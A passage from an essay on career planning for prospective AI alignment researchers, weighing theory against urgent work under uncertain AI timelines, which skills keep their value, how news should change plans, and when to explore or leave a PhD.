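so x has to be more than about 3.7 of the original 6 units. The student should therefore do urgent work first if a three-year delay preserves more than about 61% of the value of their theoretical work. If AI is fifteen years away, that is plausible for a five-year theory but much less so for a fourteen-year one.

The calculation also assumes that the student would still be able to do theory after three years of other work. Some skills survive such a change better than others. Todd (2025) argues in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* that AI makes the skills it has less valuable and those it lacks more valuable. Qureshi's summary of the later interview gives the example of engineers reviewing AI-written code, who are busier and more valuable than before. For alignment researchers, research taste is probably the safest skill to develop, because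 someone has to choose the questions whether AI comes in three years or twenty. Knowing how to get around one company's software is useful now but could be worthless by 2040. Advanced mathematics should stay useful much longer, unless AI becomes so good at it that people no longer need the skill.

News about AI should change people's plans less often than it changes their forecasts. If November's reports raised someone's chance of early AI from 60% to 75%, neither the engineer nor the student would have reason to change plans, because their thresholds are 44% and 86%. A lasting international pause could lower the engineer's forecast below 44%. The student should watch for changes in the value of the work as well as the date. If AI systems began to propose good definitions of "goal" and "belief", rather than only proving theorems about definitions people gave them, the student's 6 might fall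 to 2. Theory would then be worth 0.6 and urgent work 0.7, with no change in the forecast.

People also learn about themselves, but only if their plan gives them the chance. A reader of the argmax post objected that revisiting a plan often isn't enough if the plan produces little new evidence. A student who reads alone for two years may learn nothing about their talent for research, while a three-month project with a supervisor could show them a lot. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with small tests like this, then spending 3 to 12 months in the most promising role before reassessing.

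Another reader tried to work out how long to explore before committing, using a mathematical rule that gives about 37% of the available time to exploring. If dangerous AI were 15 years away, that would be about five and a half years, but the reader wasn't sure when the exploring had begun. Counting earlier software jobs left about three years, and counting a computer science degree left less than one. The rule was designed for problems where people can't return to an option they have rejected. Researchers often can, so the rule is probably too strict for them.

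Leaving can still be hard, because it feels like failing or letting people down. Before starting, the former student who wrote *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* resolved to reconsider later and to leave if the doctorate was no longer the right choice. When they did reconsider, they were unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed their work had any impact. Their earlier resolution helped them leave.
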